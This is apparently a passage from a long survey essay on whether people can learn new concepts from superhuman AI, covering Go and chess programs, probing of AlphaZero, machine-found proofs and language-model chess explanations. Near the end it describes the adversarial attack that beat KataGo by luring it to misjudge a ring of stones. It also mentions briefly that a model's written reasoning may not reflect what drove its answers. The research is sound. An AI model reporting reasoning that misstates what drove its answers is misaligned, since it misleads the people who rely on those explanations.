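Krenn and colleagues list inspecting a model's internals among the possible sources of inspiration. But in 2022 they knew only of inspections that had rediscovered old concepts, and they saw extracting a previously unknown concept as the main challenge.

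### Moves and habits that players took up

AlphaGo's move 37 is the most famous example of people learning from an AI system's output. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, about why the move shocked people. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn from childhood to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000.

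Silver says that people now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. He also says that top players study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero came to prefer, and that these are now the norm. He is not a neutral source, but other accounts of Go since 2016 also describe players changing their openings.

Players can't learn much from a single move, though. Move 37 showed that a shoulder hit on the fifth line can be good, but it didn't show when. Players had to work that out from more games, using the concepts they already had.

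Sadler and Regan's chess book started with many games, a better basis for a general lesson. They described a habit they called the "march of the rook's pawn". When the enemy king has castled kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn, the pawn on that edge of the board, as far as h6. There the pawn attacks a square next to the king and leaves the king less room to move. Any club player can understand this advice and try it without a computer.

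Unlike a list of best moves, the advice applies to positions AlphaZero never played. But Sadler and Regan, both strong players, had to notice the pattern and decide what it was for. They described it in terms players had used for centuries: pawns, castling and the king's freedom to move. Their method could hardly have revealed a pattern chess players had no terms for, because Sadler and Regan would have had no reason to group the games that showed it.

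### Professional Go before and after superhuman programs

Stories about famous moves don't show whether players improved. To find out, Shin and colleagues (2023), whose work Dharna and colleagues cite, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021.

To measure quality, they had a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after a player's move and after the move the program would have made. For example, if the program gave its own move a 52% chance and the player's move 49%, the player's shortfall would be three percentage points. A smaller average shortfall over many moves means better decisions. The comparison required 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, explains that the program has to be superhuman because one no better than the players couldn't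 detect their improvement.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty by looking for moves absent from the earlier historical record. They found that professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. New moves also became more frequent and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

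The improvement is good evidence that outputs changed how people play, but what people learned is less clear. A professional who memorised an opening that a program often plays would make better moves by this measure without understanding more. The first person to copy an unfamiliar machine move would also count as making a new one, although the program had found it first. And since players trained with programs much like the one used to score their moves, some of the measured improvement could come from imitating the moves that kind of program tends to choose.

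One could tell copying from understanding by looking at how players perform after an opponent leaves the memorised line. Players who have only memorised the moves should quickly fall back to the old standard, while those who have understood them should stay ahead. A better test would use positions chosen to be unlike anything published from the programs, because it would come closer to transfer as Schut and colleagues define it.

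The earlier study concludes that observing the AI's reasoning processes seems to improve human decisions. In Go software, the parts of these processes that a player can see are the candidate moves, the predicted replies and the estimated chances of winning. These are all outputs in the broad sense, since seeing them doesn't require looking at activations. So people may learn much better from outputs when those outputs include more than the final move.

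### Constructions and proofs by machine

Mathematics suits Duede's argument best, because a proof or a construction can be correct regardless of what produced it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has language models write and modify programs while a separate program scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch it, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check the first result with algebra and the second by calculating distances, without involving the language models.

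A construction like this establishes a new fact but may not explain it. A mathematician can know that 593 spheres fit without knowing why they fit or whether 594 would.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result with more ideas in it. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recounts how a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved this by using methods from algebraic number theory, a field developed for quite different purposes, to construct arrangements with more pairs.

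Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a companion paper on the same day. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. Attempts to check it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, were less successful. One team's automated translation failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that proved nothing. Another team finished a translation, but only by assuming the two deepest results instead of proving them. Confidence in the disproof therefore depends mainly on the judgement of people who understood it.

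The next major announcement came in September and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), OpenAI reported a proof that a smoothly driven flow in three dimensions can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI also released a version in Lean. Software can check that a Lean proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

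### What a proof leaves people able to do

Days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving famous problems is mainly a proxy for developing understanding. According to Sunehag, Tao thinks a solution that an autonomous system produced out of public view, using enormous computing power, would add almost no value to mathematics. This seriously challenges the idea that outputs are enough, because Tao's objection would apply even if the entire proof were correct.

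Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the question more precise by defining a system's grasp as the performance it can reach with different amounts of work, given a fixed limit on outside information. A system with poor grasp can still succeed by "grind", which means doing a lot of work. For example, a chess novice may have to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert understands almost immediately.

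A proof improves human understanding if it gives readers ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 hours to solve a typical problem in some area. If studying a machine's proof reduces this to 60, the mathematician has learned a method from it. If the next problem still takes 100 hours, the mathematician knows one more theorem but is no better at the subject. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be difficult to measure, but the definition separates the amount of computation from how much people gained. Sunehag says that the scale of the computation does not determine whether a proof improves understanding.

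The day after the Navier–Stokes proof was released, one paper used a language model to inspect the Lean version and proved a further result from the theorem. Another explained part of the construction more simply and made its central idea clearer. The first shows that people can build on the proof with a machine's help, though they may understand little of it. The second is stronger evidence that people came to understand the proof better, but it covers only part of the argument.

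Experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument for the Erdős problem before other mathematicians could absorb it. Park thinks the proof became knowledge that people could build on only because a community with the necessary training existed. He is arguing for public funding of mathematics, so he has a reason to emphasise this, but the companion paper supports his claim. None of these mathematicians needed to look at the machine's activations, because the argument was written in mathematical language and used theory they already knew.

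### Asking a system to explain itself

Perhaps a system that can write should just tell people what it knows. Krenn and colleagues propose a test for this, in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish their explanations by quality in a variety of contexts, the teacher has understood the theory and passed it on. Like Michie's ultra-strong criterion, the test depends on what the student can do afterwards.

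A fluent explanation may be wrong about the system that gave it. Sunehag notes that written reasoning steps can improve a language model's answers even when they don't faithfully reflect what determined those answers. A chess engine can't write, so another system has to explain its moves.

Press and Golubev tested how well language models do this. They chose 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish preferred one move to another by at least three-quarters of a pawn. Stockfish then played on from each move in several plausible ways. The language model had to find a motif, a feature present in the good continuations and absent from the bad ones, and write it as a short computer program that returns true or false for any position.

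The model saw four good and four bad positions, and Press and Golubev then tested its motif on 24 others. Eight of these were "nearby negatives", positions from a good continuation in which the player later threw away the advantage. They look much like the good positions, so they expose motifs that fit by accident. The generalisation score is the lowest of the three accuracies. A motif with the invented results below would score 37.5%.

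| Unseen positions | Right answer | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | True | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Bad | False | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Nearby negatives | False | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

When asked directly, the models did badly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. One of Fable 5's motifs required only a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. That motif matched the eight examples but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

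Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the same models search for general motifs beforehand. The model proposes a motif, and the computer counts how often it is true in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two rates differ by more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. After 100 proposals, it explains a particular move with the motifs that best combine general usefulness and fit to the example positions. All eight models improved, and Fable 5 scored highest, at 29.6%.

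Even 29.6% is low. Tossing a coin for each position, without looking at the board, would average about 35% because the errors would be spread evenly over the three groups. Real motifs tend to be true of a whole family of similar boards, which lowers the score sharply when the family includes nearby negatives. The comparison between the two methods is still informative, but BinProp's motifs are far from distinguishing positions that keep an advantage from similar ones that have lost it.

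The motifs contained some chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluations from sets of ten motifs, each with a fitted weight, like a tiny version of Deep Blue's formula. Evaluations built from sets with higher generalisation scores matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

Fifteen titled players also compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which method had produced them.

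| Questions | Responses | Preferred BinProp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 48.5–70.9% |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% | 49.6–82.8% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% | 48.4–94.7% |

The preference is in the expected direction, but each interval includes 50%, so it could be due to chance. Two players who saw the same question agreed only 63% of the time. The study measured which explanation players preferred, not whether they played better after reading it.

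Most of the motifs were familiar, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or dangerous passed pawns. A few were odd, such as one from Opus 5 that compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece. A player might find this useful, or it might only be an indirect measure of having the worse position. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs, so the same motif could be true of two positions for quite different reasons.

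Press and Golubev don't claim that their explanations reproduce Stockfish's reasoning. Their score measures whether a motif separates good positions from bad ones, and the language model has no access to the engine's activations. This may not matter to a player who only wants to improve. But if Stockfish's network does contain an unfamiliar concept, BinProp could miss it and still produce a useful explanation in familiar terms.

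They also tried a method that uses internals. It runs probes for 21 known chess concepts on the network of Leela Chess Zero and passes the five most relevant to a language model, which writes a commentary. With Fable 5 as the language model, the method scored 5.1%, barely more than asking directly. This is only modest evidence in favour of working from outputs, because the commentaries had to be converted into programs before scoring and the probes could only look for concepts that people had already named.

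## What AlphaZero's network taught grandmasters

Press and Golubev's method could miss an unfamiliar idea in Stockfish's network. Two teams from DeepMind and Google, with several members in common, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero's network instead. Their results bear on disputes over whether the network contains chess knowledge that the best players lack, and whether those players could learn it. Roycroft's struggle with the two-bishops endgame gives some reason to doubt that they could.

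### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

In 2021, McGrath and colleagues started from what people already knew about chess, because they reasoned that if AlphaZero's activations had no connection with human concepts, studying them further was unlikely to be useful.

The team defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took many of these functions from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, which has separate parts for features including king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 for more specific features, such as pins, forks and pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human chess. For most concepts, the team trained each probe on about 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

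The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. The team trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in a million-step training run. This showed which concepts a probe could read, where in the network, and from what stage of training. A penalty on the probes' weights forced each probe to rely on a small number of activations, so that it couldn't work out much chess by itself. As controls, the team also trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers.

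For concepts measured on a scale, the score was

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose the true king-safety scores of three positions are −1, 0 and +1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The probe's squared errors sum to 0.5. Predicting the average, 0, for every position would give 2, so r² = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

The probes for Stockfish's total score did better than this from the tenth layer on, after 64,000 training steps. AlphaZero had no access to Stockfish's formula or to human games. Many other concepts also became readable, often from about step 32,000, and a second training run gave very similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before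 any tree search.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" fitted a simple formula to AlphaZero's evaluations, using only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted piece values were close to the ones beginners learn from books. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values, so this is a clear case of a machine and people arriving at the same knowledge separately.

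| Training step | What had developed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to influence the evaluation |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Familiar opening moves quickly become favourites |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility influence the evaluation |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the conventional ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared versions of the program by looking only at their moves, without having seen these measurements. For each pair of versions, he received 100 of their games against each other. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood the value of material. In his view, the version from step 64,000 was better at attacking the king, and the one from step 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would succeed. His account agrees fairly well with the probes.

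### What the probes failed to reconstruct

Hardly any concept reached a perfect score. The probes did badly on the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and they barely detected a few concepts at any layer. Many of the failures involved pawns.

The missing part could be explained without supposing that AlphaZero has ideas of its own. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use. A concept like "threats" also mixes facts with judgement. The network may detect the same threats as Stockfish but assign them different weights, in which case the probe gets a low score even though the activations contain the facts.

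McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Most of the disagreement came halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for this, because the program searches further when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The errors reflected this difference in how the two programs search and would teach a chess player nothing.

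In well-trained networks, some concepts, such as threats and material imbalance, were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in the later ones. The later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

These probes are designed to measure the overlap between machine and human knowledge, which turned out to be large. In the 2022 version of the study, McGrath and colleagues argue that this makes the search for new concepts more promising. If human concepts can be found in a system trained by self-play, they write, researchers should expect to find existing or new concepts in a wider range of systems. The team also split the activations into factors without using labels and could interpret several of them, but concepts that people can interpret easily are the least likely to be new.

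### Five centuries of openings and a million training steps

If the network's knowledge grew in the same order as people's, there would be less reason to expect surprises at the end. McGrath and colleagues checked this for openings, where there are records of human games from 1475 onwards. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with move i. White has 20 possible first moves, and if all were equally common, the entropy would be log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. The last column of the table shows 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally common moves that would give the same entropy.

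| Player | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 7 to 8 |

Human players began by favouring one first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and gradually accepted others, while AlphaZero began with every first move and gradually dropped the bad ones. The comparison is rough because only 135 recorded games survive from before 1800, and the random exploration in AlphaZero's training keeps some weight on every move.

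AlphaZero's opening preferences also depended on the random values from which its training started, which the team varied across four runs. One example is the Ruy Lopez opening, where Black can answer White's third move by advancing the a-pawn or by playing the Berlin defence, which brings out the king's knight. For a long time, players thought the Berlin slightly worse.

| Training run | Probability of the Berlin | Probability of the a-pawn |
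|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

AlphaZero preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez in two training runs. The first run favored the traditional reply and the second favored the Berlin, so someone who had studied only the second might have concluded that AlphaZero had refuted centuries of opinion about the opening. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so either choice is reasonable. Grandmasters already knew the Berlin's merits, because Kramnik had made it fashionable.

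### Comparing the plan AlphaZero chose with one it rejected

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already labelled, so the next team needed a way to search for concepts without naming them first. This appeals to chess players because, as Lichess' blog post about the study, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, points out, an engine that learns from scratch has no human biases and might approach the game very differently.

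The team published a preprint in 2023 and a shorter, peer-reviewed paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). They looked for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a deliberate series of moves. To find promising positions, they compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The team kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves, reasoning that the difference came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

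AlphaZero's search produces many possible continuations of each position. The team compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. If the preferred line follows a plan, then some concept behind the plan should be more strongly present along it. They therefore looked for a vector **v** that solves

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every step t

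Here **z**ₜ⁺ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line, **z**ₜ⁻ are those after t moves of the rejected line, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of **v**. Making this sum small pushes most of the entries to zero, which fits the definition of a concept as containing nothing irrelevant. As written, the formula has a trivial solution in which every entry of **v** is zero. A useful version has to exclude this, for example by requiring the left-hand side to exceed the right-hand side by at least 1.

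As an invented example, suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move, the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, −2). After two moves, the difference is (2, 1, 1). With a margin of 1, the solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), since 0.5 × 2 = 1 in both cases and no vector with a smaller sum of absolute values satisfies both conditions. The third activation separated the lines equally well after the first move, but its difference changed sign after the second, so its weight is zero. In the real network, each vector has thousands of numbers, and two lines would leave far too many possible solutions. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branched off later in the preferred line, each of which imposes further conditions.

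Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The team reversed the inequality for these plans, so that the concept is weaker along the preferred line. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

The concept's prototypes are other positions where the same vector satisfies the same conditions. In one of them, White's queen and rook stand ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to the first row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The best short description they could give of the concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

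### Counting directions in two sets of games

The team first had to choose which layers to search. They recorded the activations for 17,184 positions, drawn from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games, and calculated the rank of the activations from each source. The rank is the number of independent directions that the activations cover. For example, the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

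| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The grandmasters' positions are very slightly more varied than AlphaZero's when compared as raw boards. At layer 19 of the network, however, AlphaZero's positions cover 412 more directions than the grandmasters', or about 5% more. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts absent from human games. They concentrated on layers 19 and 23.

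The difference proves very little. It implies that AlphaZero's positions reach some directions that this sample of human positions doesn't, but a direction is not a concept, and the human sample may also reach directions that AlphaZero's misses. More positions might well raise both numbers, since both are far below the maximum.

The similar input ranks don't quite rule out a simpler explanation, that AlphaZero's games just contain a wider range of positions, though the team argues that they do. The rank of the input depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares, while later layers respond to combinations of pieces. An unusual mixture of ordinary placements could therefore raise the rank inside the network without raising it at the input.

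Both columns also describe AlphaZero's activations. The grandmasters' games are only a proxy for what grandmasters know, which includes many ideas their opponents never let them carry out.

### Teaching an earlier version of the program

The search produced many vectors, but many represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these before asking any grandmaster for help.

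For the first filter, AlphaZero taught an earlier version of itself. The student was the latest saved version that agreed with AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. It therefore understood chess but apparently not the concept. The team adjusted its parameters to reduce

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where x runs over the training prototypes and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next move are from the teacher's. They then tested how often the two agreed on prototypes the student had not seen.

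As a control, the team taught other students with random positions from AlphaZero's games in which AlphaZero had a meaningful plan, because a student that copies a stronger player will probably improve whatever positions it studies. The students that studied a concept improved more on that concept than the control students did. Studying a small set of prototypes 50 times brought them to a level that ordinary self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

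The students taught with a concept also improved more on random positions than the students who had trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues treat this as a further success, and a useful concept might well help in many situations. But the prototypes may simply have been better study material, in which case part of the improvement had little to do with the particular concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes the figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it isn't the share of concepts that students were taught but didn't learn. The filter measures whether positions are useful for teaching. It doesn't establish that AlphaZero relies on the vector when it chooses a move.

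The second filter was meant to test novelty. For each layer, the team found basic directions that describe the grandmasters' games, **h**₁, **h**₂ and so on, and others that describe AlphaZero's, **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on. They tried to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each kind, and compared the errors:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²

The coefficients β and γ minimize each error. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.25 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.05. A concept passed if its score was positive for every k the team tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

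The second filter is weaker than it sounds. The team found the vectors in positions from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions should fit those positions a little better even if every grandmaster knew the idea. Even a very small advantage is enough to pass if it is consistent. Schut and colleagues chose this measure because any description in words will resemble older ideas and novelty is partly subjective. Those are fair reasons, but a number calculated from activations can't replace the judgement of someone who knows the chess literature.

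### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

The four grandmasters were all current or former world championship title holders and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, so an idea they had not seen before was probably rare.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The team divided the puzzles at random between the first and last stages. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had to work it out from examples, as chess students often do.

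The 2023 preprint gives the results as percentages, and the 2025 paper gives the numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The fourth row contains a small discrepancy: 7 out of 15 is 47%, while 44% corresponds to 7 out of 16, the total expected from the design. Added together, the four players' scores rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

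One grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on puzzles about a concept in which a quiet move prepares an unusual sacrifice. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. White can later give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which total six. White stands better after this trade because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

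In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move and, several moves later, sacrifices a pawn close to its own king. The sacrifice goes against the usual advice to keep the king sheltered, but it gains space and opens the position when Black is badly placed. The grandmaster had missed this too. After seeing the solution, the player explained in ordinary chess language why the queen move was useful and called the pawn advance "not natural".

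The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well before and after the lesson on 3, and did worse on 2. A player who did worse may have learned nothing or may have had harder puzzles the second time. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking as a possible cause. With four puzzles per concept at each stage, one unlucky miss lowers the score by 25 percentage points, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

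The grandmasters liked what they saw, calling some ideas "clever" and "something new". One said a solution was a very nice idea but hard to spot. These reactions are useful evidence because grandmasters know what top players normally consider. But each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, so only one person could judge whether a given concept was new.

### How much the scores can show

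The published average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero. But that standard error looks too small. According to the published counts, scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Recalculating from these counts gives a standard error of at least about 0.32 across the 13 concepts, even if the changes were as uniform as the counts allow. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. If we count only the direction of change, and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

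The improvement is probably real, but almost half of it came from the grandmaster who started at zero and so could not have done worse. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

The grandmasters' scores could also improve without their chess improving, because only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. A player who found a different move of equal strength got no credit. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues marked a right move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but makes the score depend on how someone interprets the player's explanation. The study therefore measured how far the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero, for AlphaZero's reasons. Since AlphaZero is the stronger player, agreeing with it more should usually make their chess better.

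The lack of a control group for the grandmasters matters more. The student network was compared with one that studied random positions. After seeing a dozen solutions full of retreats and odd sacrifices, a strong player will start looking for them, which would raise the later scores even if the player had learned nothing about the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players of this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. However, the first grandmaster solved none of the initial 12 puzzles, so that player clearly had room to look harder.

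A better experiment would test all the players on the same puzzles, which would involve a single concept. Before the test, half of the players would see AlphaZero's solutions for that concept, and the other half would see its solutions for a different one. If both groups improved equally, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. World-class grandmasters are hard to recruit, but the experiment could use a larger group of ordinary grandmasters and accept that some concepts might be beyond them.

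Outsiders would struggle to run this experiment on the same network because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The team also withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, but it published all the puzzles. Others could try the same method on a similar network using the open engine Leela Chess Zero.

### A new idea or a new use for old ones

Grandmasters already know about queen sacrifices, provoking a pawn to advance, and giving up a pawn for space. AlphaZero's moves combined these ideas in positions where the players hadn't thought of using them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people associate particular ideas with particular kinds of position, while AlphaZero learned its own associations and gives less weight to material.

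This result may count as machine-unique knowledge under the team's definition, which includes new connections between existing concepts. That definition is quite reasonable for chess, because players have always made progress by discovering that a familiar idea works somewhere unexpected. But the result doesn't show that AlphaZero has a concept that people lacked the underlying ideas for, as eighteenth-century physicists did for entropy.

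It is also uncertain whether each vector represents a single idea. The provoked-pawn and pawn-sacrifice puzzles are grouped together because the same vector satisfies the conditions in both. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the positions have in common for AlphaZero. They mention exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, a description that would fit many good moves.

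To explain the concept further, they drew a graph connecting its vector to the vectors of concepts that already had names. The graph linked the concept to space, the amount of the board a side controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links make sense for the puzzles, but they describe a possibly new idea only by its resemblance to old ones. A player would still find it hard to tell from the links when to retreat the queen.

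These concepts faced a more demanding test than the habits Sadler and Regan found in AlphaZero's games. The team found them without deciding in advance what to look for, and the players had to apply them to positions they hadn't seen. But nobody has yet put one of these concepts into a sentence that another player could use, while any club player can repeat the advice about pushing the rook's pawn.

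It is also unclear how much the vectors contributed. The grandmasters saw only positions with AlphaZero's moves, not the vectors or activations. A coach could have collected such positions by choosing ones where AlphaZero and strong players disagree. Testing whether the vectors helped would require comparing puzzles grouped by vector with equally difficult puzzles grouped at random.

### Later layers in a chess transformer

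AlphaZero's network is an older type, built to process grids. Researchers have since looked for human concepts in transformers trained on chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but the accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

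Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". This fits AlphaZero, where threats and material imbalance were also easier to read in the earlier layers. If their description is right, AlphaZero's network may not be unusual, and the most interesting chess may lie in the layers that choose the move.

But the fall in accuracy shows only that a familiar concept has become harder to detect. A network that has already used a knight's outpost to compare two moves may not need to keep representing it. The last layers have to produce a move or a score, and both are familiar to people. The low accuracy is a reason to look for unfamiliar concepts in those layers, but to show that one has replaced the old concepts, researchers would have to find it, change it and see how the play changes.

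### Go programs that misjudge a living group

The grandmasters were scored on the assumption that AlphaZero's choice is right. Go provides the best-known warning against trusting a superhuman network that much. Programs that beat every professional can misjudge whether a group of stones lives, meaning that the opponent can't capture it, even though judging this is one of the first skills a beginner learns.

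In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well in general. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo played as though the ring was safe until it was too late to save it.

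People could understand the trick from the games and use it themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. He had learned something from a machine, but it was a fault in another machine. Any competent player can see that the ring is in danger, so this knowledge belongs to H − M.

If someone had found a direction in KataGo's activations that meant "this group is safe", it would have accurately reflected the network's judgment and been right in nearly every position, but wrong about groups that form a ring. Testing it on thousands of ordinary games would hardly have revealed the error, because such rings are rare in normal play. Training KataGo on these positions helped against the attacks already known, but Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that newly trained attackers could still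 beat the improved versions.

The chess puzzles are less vulnerable to this danger because other engines can check them. Engines that learned in a different way are better checks, since two similar networks may make the same wrong evaluation. The attack on KataGo, for example, also worked on other Go programs trained by self-play, though less often.

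## What networks trained on biological and medical data have shown

Researchers can use a second chess engine to test an idea taken from AlphaZero, but they have no such engine to settle whether a pattern in someone's blood is a sign of disease. Medical data come from particular patients, clinics and machines, and a network learns to use anything in the data that improves its predictions, even a difference between two hospitals' scanners. Disputes about discoveries in these networks are therefore mostly about whether a pattern reflects something in the body or is an artefact of how the data were collected.

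### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

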